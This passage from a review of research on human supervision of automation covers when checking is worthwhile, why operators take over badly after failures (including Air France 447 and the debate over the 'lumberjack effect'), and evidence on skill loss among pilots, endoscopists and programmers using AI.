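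The critics are right about accident reports in which "complacent" means little more than "missed something". They are less convincing about experiments that measure how often people look and compare it with a stated standard. In those experiments, "complacent" describes a measurable shortfall, although it still does not explain why people fell short.

### When a check is worth making

A simple rule can supply the missing standard. A check is worthwhile if the loss it can be expected to prevent is greater than its cost:

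failure rate × chance that the check catches a failure × cost of a missed failure > cost of the check

Suppose an office worker uses software to prepare invoices. Checking an invoice takes one minute and catches 80 per cent of errors, and each error that gets through takes 60 minutes to fix later. Checking a faulty invoice therefore saves 48 minutes on average, so checking every invoice saves time overall only if more than one in 48, or about 2.1 per cent, is wrong.

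Suppose a worker checks invoices processed by software. Each check takes one minute and catches four in five errors, and each error caught saves an hour. If 5 per cent of invoices are wrong, checking 1,000 of them takes 1,000 minutes and saves 2,400. If the software improves so that only 1 per cent are wrong, the same checking catches eight errors and saves only 480 minutes, so the worker should stop. That is a good decision, although it would look like a collapse in vigilance to someone who measured only the share of errors caught, which falls from four in five to none. The number of uncaught errors stays the same, at ten in every 1,000 invoices.

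There is some evidence that people do weigh the effort of checking against the stakes. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), which analyses how much time AI saves once checking is counted, cites an experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which people did this. It also compares a worker who knows the machine's error rate with one who trusts it too much. If the second worker thinks the invoice software makes a third as many errors as it really does, they will not start checking until the true error rate passes 6.25 per cent. At a true rate of 5 per cent, this mistake wastes an average of 1.4 minutes per invoice. At 1 per cent it makes no difference, because checking is not worthwhile and neither worker does it.

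Over-trust is therefore hard to identify from behaviour alone. *Counting the Bandages* discusses an experiment in which consultants used an AI model for a task that looked like their ordinary work but that the model handled badly. They finished faster and were wrong more often than consultants without the model. They may have trusted it too much, or they may have had little to lose from a mistake in an experiment, in which case a well-informed person would also have checked little. The paper suggests varying the stakes or telling participants how often the model is wrong. People who start checking once they know the error rate had probably misjudged it. If people know the error rate and still don't check when checking is clearly worthwhile, habit is a better explanation.

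### Where the rule misleads

The rule depends on an accurate estimate of the failure rate, and people usually base that estimate on a past in which little went wrong. In the invoice example, the worker would need to check about 180 invoices in a row without finding an error to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below the 2.1 per cent threshold. If a missed error wasted 100 hours instead of one, the threshold would fall to about one in 4,800, and the worker would need about 18,000 clean checks. The more damage a failure would do, therefore, the harder it is to use experience to justify skipping a check. Invoices that nobody checked do not count towards the total, although people may remember them as successes.

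A good record can also mislead people because conditions change. In May 2015 a team of track workers near Doncaster walked back from their site while trains were still running. Nothing happened, so after lunch they assumed it was safe to do it again, and they had a near miss. No automation was involved, but they made the same kind of inference as someone who stops checking a machine after a good run. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch found that in more than half of the incidents it analysed, circumstances on site had changed from those the safety plan assumed. A few checks can be worth making even when the rule doesn't justify them, because they can show people that the failure rate has gone up.

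The person who decides whether to check may not be the one who bears the loss. Suppose the worker loses only six of the 60 minutes that an error wastes, and customers and colleagues lose the rest. Checking then saves the worker time only if more than about 21 per cent of invoices are wrong. At an error rate of 10 per cent, skipping the check saves the worker time but raises the total time spent by everyone, including the worker, by almost four minutes per invoice. Even a worker who judges the odds perfectly can make this choice if they leave out the 54 minutes that other people lose.

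The rule also treats the ability to catch failures as fixed, although it may depend on practice. Suppose 3 per cent of invoices are wrong. A worker who catches 80 per cent of errors should check, because each check saves an average of 1.44 minutes. If the worker gets out of practice and catches only 40 per cent, a check saves 0.72 minutes and is no longer worth making. Checking less then makes the worker worse at checking, which makes it look reasonable to check even less. A worker who follows the rule at every step may therefore be unable to catch failures when the machine starts to make more of them.

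An organisation can get into the same position deliberately. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* models an employer that pays for both an automatic checker and human skill. As the checker improves, extra skill is worth less on days when the checker is working, so an employer that minimises its expected costs may invest less in skill. People may then catch fewer failures than before when the checker is down. This result assumes that human skill adds something even while the checker is working. If people mattered only as a backup, a better checker would not by itself make their skill less valuable.

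*Ascertaining Learning* (2026), a paper on AI in university mathematics, notes that some answers have a quick, limited check. For example, anyone who can multiply can confirm that two numbers are the factors of a third. But judging a long argument about an unfamiliar problem takes much the same competence as producing it. Students who leave that work to AI may never learn to tell which answers need checking. They would then be unable to apply the rule, because they could not estimate either the failure rate or their own chance of catching a failure. The paper argues this but does not measure how often it happens.

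### Why the explanation matters for remedies

A manager who thinks staff have been careless will probably tell them to pay attention, retrain them or discipline them. None of the three accounts gives much reason to expect this to work. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, which affects teams as well as individuals. If inattention is a habit that grows when busy people use a consistently reliable machine, the manager has to change the conditions, for example by removing some of the competing tasks or giving people regular turns at doing the job themselves.

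If operators are already dividing their attention well, telling them to watch the machine more closely could make things worse, because they would have to watch something else less. Making faults stay visible for longer or making checks quicker would be better. Operators sometimes do this themselves. Hollnagel and Dekker describe a study of anaesthetic teams whose new monitoring equipment did not, as delivered, let them follow rapid changes in blood pressure. The teams worked out an elaborate way of setting up the display and repeated it before every operation so they could see what they needed at a glance.

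If operators are less cautious because caution has drawbacks for them, their employer can reduce those drawbacks. Many airlines have a "no fault go-around policy", which Dekker mentions in *Punishing People or Learning from Failure?*. Under this policy, a pilot who breaks off a landing faces no awkward questions afterwards, which makes caution easier without requiring anyone to become more attentive.

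Dropping the word "complacency" can also change what investigators recommend. Gemma Innes-Jones, a safety consultant, proposed in 2012 that they ask instead whether people had failed to perceive the risk or had perceived it and been willing to accept it. Aerossurance reports that the Rail Accident Investigation Branch considered this approach and recommended that the railway improve how it develops leadership, risk perception and staff's ability to challenge unsafe decisions. This is more specific than telling people not to be complacent, but most of it is still aimed at the workers. The finding that site conditions had often changed from the plan suggests that the planning needs at least as much attention.

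Operators cannot catch some failures, no matter how much they check. Hollnagel and Dekker give the example of the Boeing 737 MAX airliner, whose software pushed the nose down in two fatal accidents. When the first happened, in October 2018, pilots did not know the software existed, so they could not have monitored it.

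## Why do people take over badly when automation fails?

People take over badly mainly because, after noticing a failure, they must still work out what the automation was doing, what has gone wrong and what to do about it. They often have only a minute or two to do this, while the aircraft keeps flying or the plant keeps running. Someone who has only been watching has done little of this work in advance. Experiments support this explanation fairly well, but they are less clear about whether giving a machine more of the task makes takeovers worse for trained professionals, which researchers have debated since 2018.

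A cook who takes over a half-finished stew from an injured colleague may be the better cook, but doesn't know whether the salt has gone in, how long the meat has been cooking or why the heat is so low. The cook can learn some of this by looking and tasting, but the stew may burn in the meantime.

### Watching and doing

Researchers call this difficulty the out-of-the-loop performance problem. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris measured the problem, which Bainbridge had only described, in *Out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation* (1995). They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that gives advice by applying rules, and then made the system fail. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. How much awareness people lost depended largely on how much control they had kept while the system was working.

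Operators can lose awareness because they monitor inattentively or because they get less feedback, as when a paper-maker moves to a control room and can no longer touch the sheet. Endsley and Kiris thought a third cause best explained their results, which was that people had gone from working out answers to receiving them. If they were right, telling operators to watch more carefully will not solve the problem, because an attentive operator may see every reading and still not think about what the readings mean together. In a 2000 presentation, Endsley accordingly distinguished detecting a failure from understanding the state of the system.

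People remember a word better if they have produced it themselves than if they have only read it, which psychologists call the generation effect. The psychologist Christopher Wickens applies this to automation in a talk for NASA, *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (2021). An operator who chooses each action should remember what has happened so far better than one who watches a machine choose.

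The 1995 experiment shows that low awareness and slow decisions occur together within a single session, long before anyone could have lost a skill through disuse. It doesn't prove that low awareness caused the slow decisions, since people who found the task difficult might have done badly on both measures.

### Air France 447

Wickens lists the loss of Air France flight 447 among the disasters in which people could not cope when automation failed. On 1 June 2009, the aircraft was cruising over the Atlantic at 35,000 feet, from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, when ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings became inconsistent, and the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected. The captain had left the cockpit about eight minutes earlier, and two copilots were in charge. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected,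 killing all 228 people on board.

The July 2012 final report by the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, shows that the crew noticed the failure immediately, so complacency did not make them miss it. One copilot said "I have the controls" as the autopilot disconnected, and 11 seconds later the other said that they had lost the speeds. The speed on the left-hand display was wrong for only 29 seconds. The pilots had a procedure for unreliable airspeed, but they never connected it with what they were seeing.

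The flying pilot's first reactions look like startle. He moved his sidestick almost from stop to stop to control the roll, and he raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds, which put the aircraft into a steep climb. He did this before he could have formed much of a theory about the fault. But a flight recorder doesn't measure surprise, and a pilot with little practice at flying by hand at that height might have moved the stick the same way.

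Loss of awareness explains more of what followed. The other copilot saw that they were climbing and told his colleague to descend. The flying pilot agreed, but did not lower the nose enough. Forty-six seconds after the autopilot disconnected, a continuous stall warning began. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift, and the remedy is to lower the nose. The flying pilot applied full thrust and kept raising the nose. Neither copilot mentioned the warning. The BEA thought the flying pilot might have mistaken the noise and shaking for signs that the aircraft was going too fast. He may also not have realised that the flight controls had switched to a mode that no longer protected the aircraft from stalling, although his colleague had read out the message.

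The captain was out of the loop because he had been away from the cockpit until about a minute and a half after the disconnection. When he returned, the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute but was still near the height it had been at when he left. The copilots told him that they had lost control and had tried everything. He would have had to question them to find out what had happened, and there was no time.

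The cockpit displays and alarms made the crew's task harder. The flight director, a pair of crossbars on the main display that show the pilot where to point the aircraft, disappeared and later came back in a mode set for a climb of 1,400 feet a minute. The BEA thought the flying pilot had probably tried to follow it. Another alarm had sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning, so the crew may not have picked out the new sound. The stall warning then stopped when the speed readings became invalid, although the aircraft was still deeply stalled. When the pilot later correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again.

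The other copilot switched the source of his colleague's speed display, apparently to give him a valid reading. But the original source was about to recover, so the switch kept a wrong speed on the display for longer.

Training contributed too. The BEA concluded that a better understanding of flight at high altitude could have helped the pilots considerably. Pilots learn to recover from a stall in their first hours of training and rarely meet one afterwards, but the safety rules relied on them remembering what to do. The flying pilot may have remembered a rule for the wrong situation. The crossbars were leading him towards a nose-up angle of about 12.5 degrees, the angle in the stall procedure for take-off.

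The accident shows that a crew can notice a failure within seconds and still not understand it four minutes later. We can't tell how much of this crew's confusion came from having had the autopilot on. Pilots who had flown by hand all night would have faced the same crossbars and intermittent warning, and they might not have done better. Crews in earlier incidents had often told investigators that they doubted the stall warning, which suggests the problem did not begin with these pilots. The report's 41 recommendations covered cockpit design, certification and airline oversight as well as training.

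### The lumberjack effect

Researchers can test whether automation itself makes takeovers worse by giving people different amounts of it and then making it fail. Wickens and colleagues expected that people with more automation would do better while it worked and worse when it failed. They called this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

In a hospital, for instance, a machine could gather information by flagging an abnormal blood pressure, analyse it by diagnosing the cause, choose an action by recommending a drug, and carry out that action by running the pump that delivers it. The degree of automation rises as the machine takes over later stages or does more of the work within a stage.

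In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the team ranked the conditions within each one by degree of automation and by performance, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of +1 would mean that performance improved with every step up in automation, and −1 that it got worse with every step.

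| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The benefit of automation while it works is well supported, but the harm when it fails is less certain. Five of the nine experiments on breakdowns found that people did worse after more automation, and the average effect was statistically significant (p = 0.03) on a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect only in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test, which allows for effects in either direction, would give about 0.06 for performance and 0.10 for situation awareness, both above the usual threshold of 0.05. Some of the experiments also counted mistakes, such as following wrong advice, as signs of poor awareness, so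 poor awareness measured that way can't explain those mistakes.

The team also looked for the point at which automation starts to harm people's performance after a failure, and placed it between automation that analyses information and automation that chooses an action. In the six experiments that had compared automation on either side of this boundary, more automation went with worse performance after a failure, with a correlation of −0.90 (the strongest possible is −1). This fits the generation effect, because people who still choose the actions have to keep thinking about the situation.

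However, only two of those six experiments had measured how people performed by hand after a breakdown, and both came from the same laboratory in Berlin. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) describe one of them in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*. 56 engineering students ran a simulated life-support system for a space capsule, keeping oxygen, pressure and temperature within limits. Some had no help, and the others had one of three aids. The first diagnosed each fault, the second also recommended what to do, and the third did both and then carried out the plan once the student agreed. Students had trouble returning to manual control only after using the third aid. The difficulty therefore appeared one stage later than the proposed boundary.

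*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), an experiment with 30 people, also suggests that the problem comes from automating the later stage. Having the automation carry out the task helped people while it worked, but they recovered less well when it failed.

A robot-arm experiment that Wickens describes fits the earlier boundary better. People moved a simulated arm by hand, by following an orange guidance line, or by letting an autopilot follow the line. After practice and six faultless runs, the system received wrong coordinates and the line led into a table. The autopilot users, who had done best on the normal runs, did worst on this one, while those who steered along the line did little worse than people without it. But participants had to notice that the line was wrong before they could take over, so the result mixes poor monitoring with poor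 recovery. Together these experiments suggest that people perform worse after a failure when the machine had been acting for them than when it had only been informing them. It remains unclear whether the problem begins when the machine chooses the action or when it carries it out.

### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

Most of the people in these experiments were students who had learned the task a few hours earlier. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), noted that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone else. Only one of those four measured performance after a breakdown. It tested air traffic controllers and found no effect of the degree of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning argued that designers of complex plants should not rely on predictions drawn mainly from simple laboratory tasks.

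*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019) reports a test of eight crews of licensed operators in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole nuclear plant's control room. A computerised system helped the crews follow operating procedures, and each crew worked at all four of its degrees of automation, which ranged from manual upwards.

Skraaning and Jamieson (2024) describe each session in a later rejoinder. The crew first spent about half an hour testing the plant's pressure relief valves, and one stuck open. The crew was supposed to close a second valve to block it. The experimenters then caused a different fault, such as a leak or an electrical failure, and finally an automatic shutdown of the reactor. Both events made the stuck valve a problem again, and the crew had to block it quickly to avoid losing coolant.

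The degree of automation made no significant difference to the crews' workload or to how they handled the failure. Their situation awareness increased significantly with more automation (p = 0.01), the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. The degree of automation accounted for 30 per cent of the variation in awareness scores.

### Did the automation fail?

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020) that the test had used the wrong kind of failure. A valve stuck open, but the system that guided the crew through the procedures kept working as intended. There is no obvious reason why a system that helps people manage plant faults would make them worse at it. In a proper test, the guidance system itself would have stopped working, recommended a wrong step or failed to report something important.

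The distinction is less clear in practice. Skraaning and Jamieson explain that the stuck valve prevented the automation from going on to the next step, so the crew had to intervene. The Air France autopilot did not malfunction in the ordinary sense either. It disconnected when the speed readings became unreliable, and Wickens counts that accident as an automation failure. If it belongs in the category, the stuck valve arguably does too.

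The critics' objection still has force, because a system that stops is much easier to deal with than one that continues with wrong instructions, and the nuclear crews never faced the second problem. Also, in a 2018 table, Jamieson and Skraaning listed the result of what appears to be the same experiment under routine performance and left the entry for performance after a breakdown blank. In 2019 they treated the result as a measure of failure performance and said the experiment had no measure of routine performance. Without both measures, the experiment could not show whether any gains from automation in routine work made up for any losses when it failed.

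Another weakness was that the study had only eight crews, so a real difference could have gone undetected. Jamieson and Skraaning accepted that the original analysis might have had this problem and added data from two more scenarios. The effects of automation on response time and performance were again far from significant (p = 0.78 and p = 0.70). Skraaning and Jamieson give the larger analysis a statistical power of 0.94, meaning a 94 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size they assumed. A large effect in those scenarios is therefore unlikely, though they could still have missed a smaller one.

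Crews also faced a stuck valve in every session, so they might have come to expect it. Wickens stresses that people cope worst with the first failure, when it is a complete surprise. Skraaning and Jamieson answer that the solution did not become obvious with repetition. Some crews found it and others didn't, and their timing varied a lot. That shows the task stayed difficult, but the crews could still have expected the valve to stick.

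The awareness result is harder to interpret. After each scenario, operators rated how important various plant readings had been, and the researchers counted how often these ratings agreed with those of experts. Wickens and colleagues objected that an operator can know that the state of a valve is important without knowing whether it is open. Similarly, the Air France copilots presumably knew that airspeed was important, but that did not tell them how fast they were flying. Skraaning and Jamieson replied that experienced operators keep track of important developments as they work and can recall them afterwards, and that stopping a realistic simulation to ask questions would have disrupted it. Those are reasonable grounds for choosing the measure, but they do not show that it captured what the operators knew when the valve stuck.

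The operators themselves thought that more automation left them further out of the loop. Wickens and colleagues wanted to give this evidence more weight, while Jamieson and Skraaning thought it might reflect unfamiliarity with the system or a dislike of automation. By contrast, *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) reports a Macquarie University study in which people using automated driving overestimated their awareness and readiness to respond, and recognised hazards more slowly than people who were driving. Operators' reports of their own awareness are therefore weak evidence for either side.

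The two sides' results could both be right. The nuclear experiment is good evidence that automating a procedure need not make trained crews much worse at handling plant faults, but it provides little evidence about crews whose procedure system gives them wrong instructions. The 2014 analysis is better evidence about sudden breakdowns, but mostly for beginners doing simplified tasks.

### Newer tests

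Few experiments with professionals come close to settling the dispute. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014), 12 professional pilots flew a simulator in which a computer found and identified targets. The pilots responded faster on a monitoring task when they kept the final decision to release a weapon than when the computer did everything. This fits the lumberjack effect, but the experiment measured monitoring during the flight, not recovery from a failure.

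A 2021 study by Fitri Trapsilawati and colleagues, which Wickens describes, tested how people recover when automation fails. Forty-eight people with experience of air traffic control used an aid that recommended how to keep aircraft apart. It worked perfectly for several blocks of traffic, then recommended a manoeuvre that would send one aircraft into the path of another. Performance dropped sharply on this first failure, but much less among the half of the participants who had an extra display showing the aircraft's heights. They also answered more questions about the traffic correctly.

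This supports the view that people respond badly partly because they lack a picture of the situation, since giving them the information improved both their awareness and their response. But the study does not test the whole lumberjack effect. As Wickens acknowledges, it did not include the failure of a less automated aid, so it cannot show that performance suffers more when a more automated one fails.

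Researchers also stage a narrow range of failures. Skraaning and Jamieson cite Kanaan and Donmez's review of 164 driving automation studies, many of which used similar takeover scenarios. Only two used what Skraaning and Jamieson call systemic failures, in which parts of a system work badly together, such as when a faulty sensor sends bad readings to an otherwise sound controller. Their group has begun testing such failures with nuclear operators, first to see whether the failures cause serious difficulty in a realistic control room.

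## Do operators lose the skills they no longer use?

Someone who understands what has gone wrong still needs the skill to deal with it. Operators lose skills they no longer use, but some skills last much longer than others. Airline pilots who have supervised automation for most of their careers can still handle an aircraft's controls well. But many have trouble keeping track of a flight without the computer or working out which instrument is wrong, and a supervisor needs those skills more than skill at the controls. In medicine, one widely reported study found that doctors did worse at unaided work within months of getting an AI tool, but two others found no decline. The best-known experiment with programmers is about failing to learn skills rather than losing them.

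Suppose a firm buys software that values its assets. A senior accountant who used to do this by hand may forget how, and a junior one who joins later may never learn. Either may also fail to notice when a figure looks wrong, and so not think to check the software's calculation.

*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* uses "deskilling" for forgetting a skill and "never-skilling" for failing to acquire it in the first place, which Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2025) call "upskilling inhibition" in *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine*. Researchers have to test the same people before and after they stop using a skill to show that it has decayed, whereas showing that newcomers are not acquiring it requires comparing people who learn with the machine and people who learn without it.

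The senior accountant has real counterparts. In 2018 Tapani Rinta-Kahila, an information-systems researcher, published a study of accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade. When they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks, according to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*

### Pilots

In a 1971 study, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency, kept them from flying for four months and then tested them again. The pilots could still scan the instruments and work the controls, but they had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, remembering which steps were left, picturing the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal situations. US rules reflect this difference. A pilot who stops flying loses the right to fly on instruments after six months but can still fly alone by sight for almost two years.

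Airline pilots fly regularly, so automation takes away only part of their practice. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested how well pilots keep their manual flying skills. They put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, in a simulator and varied how much automation they could use. Eleven of the pilots at least sometimes practised flying by hand with the flight director on, but only two practised without it.

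The pilots' control skills had mostly held up. During arrival, they strayed from their assigned speed on four of 48 occasions with the autopilot on, 11 when they steered by hand with the flight director, and seven with neither. They strayed from their assigned height once with the autopilot and five times in each of the other conditions. None of these differences was statistically significant, but a test with only 16 pilots could have missed a real one. When the pilots had to break off a landing and climb away, they held their speed better with less automation. They strayed from it on 12 of 32 occasions when they steered by hand but left the thrust to the computer, and on two of 32 when they did everything themselves. Because of the extra errors during arrival, Casner and colleagues suspected a problem with the automatic thrust, or with pilots' understanding of it, when the autopilot is off.

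The pilots did much worse when they navigated by radio beacon, which none of them had been practising, than when they navigated by computer. Only one of the 16 made no mistakes. Fifteen tuned the beacon correctly and 15 reached it, but seven were at least two nautical miles off in judging where they had to give up the landing. Three went below the minimum height, and six then failed to fly the heading printed on the chart.

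These pilots remembered how to work the old equipment, but they did not keep looking at the chart, work out where they were or decide what had to happen next. Few airline pilots will ever need to tune a beacon on a real flight, but anyone who supervises a navigation computer needs to know where the aircraft should be.

The researchers also disabled the system that warns of instrument faults, then made three instruments or groups of instruments malfunction. With one exception, every pilot said aloud each time that something was wrong, but many got little further in diagnosing the fault. When the altimeter lagged, five pilots never compared it with the others in the cockpit, and 12 drifted more than 300 feet from their assigned height. The drift set off an alert, which may be how some of them noticed the fault. Only nine pilots worked out what was wrong with a skewed heading indicator.

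The last fault resembled the one on Air France 447, with every airspeed reading wrong. Fifteen pilots diagnosed it, but 15 also slowed down enough to trigger the stall warning, and half of the group triggered it at least four times. Most did lower the nose at the first warning.

Casner and colleagues had no earlier test of the same pilots, so they could not measure how much anyone had declined. Some pilots may never have been good at diagnosing odd faults. Three of the 16 did not report considerable early training in it, and pilots who practised it in their airline's refresher courses did no better than the rest. Pilots whose minds wandered more often made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). The researchers took this as a sign that pilots keep their skills by actively following what the computer does. It could also mean that pilots whose minds wander make more mistakes during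 the test, whatever their skills.

### Endoscopists

During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist uses a flexible camera to look for growths in the large bowel, especially adenomas, which can turn into cancer. AI tools now mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how endoscopists perform when the marks are missing.

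A study covered 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres introduced an AI tool in late 2021 and switched it on for some days and off for others. In the three months before its introduction, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies (226 of 795). In the three months after, the rate on days without AI was 22.4 per cent (145 of 648), a fall of six percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference.

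Endoscopists still need this skill to supervise the tool. They have to move the camera to show the whole bowel lining, and they have to spot the growths that the tool misses.

But these endoscopists probably didn't lose a skill through disuse. They averaged more than 27 years of experience and did almost as many unaided colonoscopies in the second period as in the first. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who rely on AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. In an experiment by Troya and colleagues, endoscopists moved their eyes less when they had an AI tool. Someone who gets used to waiting for the tool's marks might search less thoroughly without it. That would be more a bad habit than a lost ability, and it might be easier to reverse.

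The fall may also have had little to do with AI. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies they did nearly doubled. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier endoscopists may have hurried. The researchers had no data on how long each inspection took, so they could not check whether endoscopists hurried. Even on days with AI, the detection rate was 25.3 per cent, lower than the unaided rate before AI was introduced. That difference was not statistically significant, but it is consistent with the later patients having fewer adenomas.

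The fall was also uneven. The detection rate for the five female endoscopists dropped from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, while the rate for the 14 men dropped only from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent. The women therefore account for about two-thirds of the overall fall. The centres that started with the highest rates fell furthest, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that an unusually good run before the AI arrived could explain this. But detection fell at all four centres.

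Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline. In a letter published under the study's own title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accepted the result but interpreted it as "skill reallocation". They argued that endoscopists who can count on the marks spend less effort scanning each image and more on exposing the whole bowel lining and judging which growths matter. The Polish figures give this little support, because the number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy stayed the same. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori called the study "hypothesis-generating". They also cited a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann as evidence that too much automation weakens pilots' manual skills. Casner and colleagues, however,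 found those skills largely intact, though a little rusty.

Yuichi Mori also worked on a trial in Norway, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). The trial followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before, during and after their use of an AI tool. Seven had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies when the trial began, and the other six had done more.

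| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | Later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Polish figures are the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found an adenoma. The Norwegian figures are the share with a polyp of at least five millimetres, so the two countries' levels are not directly comparable.

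Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after it stopped using AI than before it started. For the experienced endoscopists, the odds of finding a polyp were 7 per cent lower, with a confidence interval from 24 per cent lower to 12 per cent higher. A decline as large as the Polish one, a 31 per cent fall in the odds, is therefore unlikely, but a smaller one is possible. The less experienced group is harder to judge, because its members had about a year and a half between the first and last phases to improve anyway, and this could hide a loss of skill. Three of the seven also did no more than 25 colonoscopies in the last phase.

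Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Any harm might therefore last only as long as people keep switching between working with and without AI. But Okumura and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a centre where only half the rooms had AI, and unaided detection there did not decline over three years. If switching made endoscopists careless, unaided detection should have declined at this centre too, unless three more years of practice made up for it.

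*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. That study is weak evidence that AI makes experienced doctors lose their skill, because two later results go against it and nobody can rule out a change in the patients.

### Programmers

In a randomised trial published in 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of the AI company Anthropic gave 52 software engineers a basic coding task. Everyone could search the web and read instructions, and half also had an AI assistant. All of them then took a quiz on what the task had taught them. Scientific American reports that those with the assistant scored 50 per cent on average and the others 67 per cent. The engineers with the assistant did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors in code.

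Because the assistant was assigned at random, this is better evidence of cause and effect than the pilot study or the Polish one. But the engineers had done the work without learning the ideas behind it, rather than forgetting something they already knew. Kevin Crowston, an information scientist at Syracuse University, told Scientific American that such people are "basically borrowing skills from the AI".

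Reviewing AI-written code requires diagnosing errors, so the participants failed to acquire a skill they would need to supervise AI. But a quiz taken right after a single task doesn't measure what engineers know after a year of working with AI. Some might learn the ideas later, when a bug forces them to.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports similar results from other controlled studies, which repeatedly find that AI help can improve people's immediate work while leaving their later unaided ability the same or worse. The results vary a great deal with how people interact with the AI. The paper does not conclude that AI is eroding learning on a large scale, because nobody can currently tell. Experiments can measure learning only in small groups, and AI companies' records, though they cover enormous numbers of users, mostly show people using skills they already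 have.

### Successors who never had the skill

Bainbridge worried about operators who had never done the job by hand. The studies of pilots and endoscopists cannot show whether she was right, because their participants had manual experience. All 16 of Casner's pilots reported that they had practiced considerably without an autopilot or flight director early on. Casner and colleagues warned that their reassuring result about control skills might no longer hold if airlines trained pilots differently. Even the less experienced Norwegian endoscopists had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial and about 100 more before they got the AI tool.

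An organisation might not notice its workforce gradually losing a skill. Suppose a department of 20 people replaces one of its longest-serving members each year with someone who has only ever worked with AI. After ten years, half the staff have never done the job unaided. The department's results may look as good as ever, because the AI is working and the longer-serving staff handle the unusual cases. The department will find out how well the newer half can work unaided only when the AI fails and no longer-serving colleague is around.

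A trainee may also come to regard an AI tool's mistake as correct if the tool makes it often enough. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* calls this "mis-skilling" and describes it as possible at any stage of a career. It is a particular problem for oversight, because the trainee ends up judging the tool by standards learned from it.

Rinta-Kahila expects the same problem to appear in programming, accounting and law as AI takes over the basic tasks that beginners used to do. The Anthropic trial makes this forecast more plausible, but researchers would need to follow beginners for years to test it.

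### Skills that may not be worth keeping

Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System in Ohio, once worried about how younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would cope with complications, because they did not know how to open a patient's abdomen. He says in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) that 15 or 20 years later, surgeons can deal with many of those complications without opening the abdomen.

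Charlotte Blease, who writes about AI in medicine, argues in a post on the health forum HIFA that if AI becomes consistently better at a task, making doctors do it just to preserve their expertise could harm patients. Colonoscopy may be an example. In a randomised comparison covering more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals, adenoma detection rose by four percentage points at the sites that adopted AI and fell slightly at the others, according to AGA's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. A hospital that did without AI to preserve its endoscopists' skills would probably miss adenomas that AI would have helped them find.

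This reply works well for skills needed only to do the job by hand, provided the machine is dependable or somebody else can step in. Airlines would lose little if pilots forgot how to tune a radio beacon. It works less well for skills that people also use to check the machine, such as knowing where the aircraft should be, seeing a polyp that the software has not marked or finding an error in code. An organisation can safely lose those skills only if it has another way to catch the machine's mistakes.

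Chehade's younger colleagues turned out not to need open surgery because the technology improved, but nobody could have been sure it would while they were training. Until it did, a patient with a serious complication still needed a surgeon who knew how to open the abdomen.

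## Can better automation make the whole system less safe?

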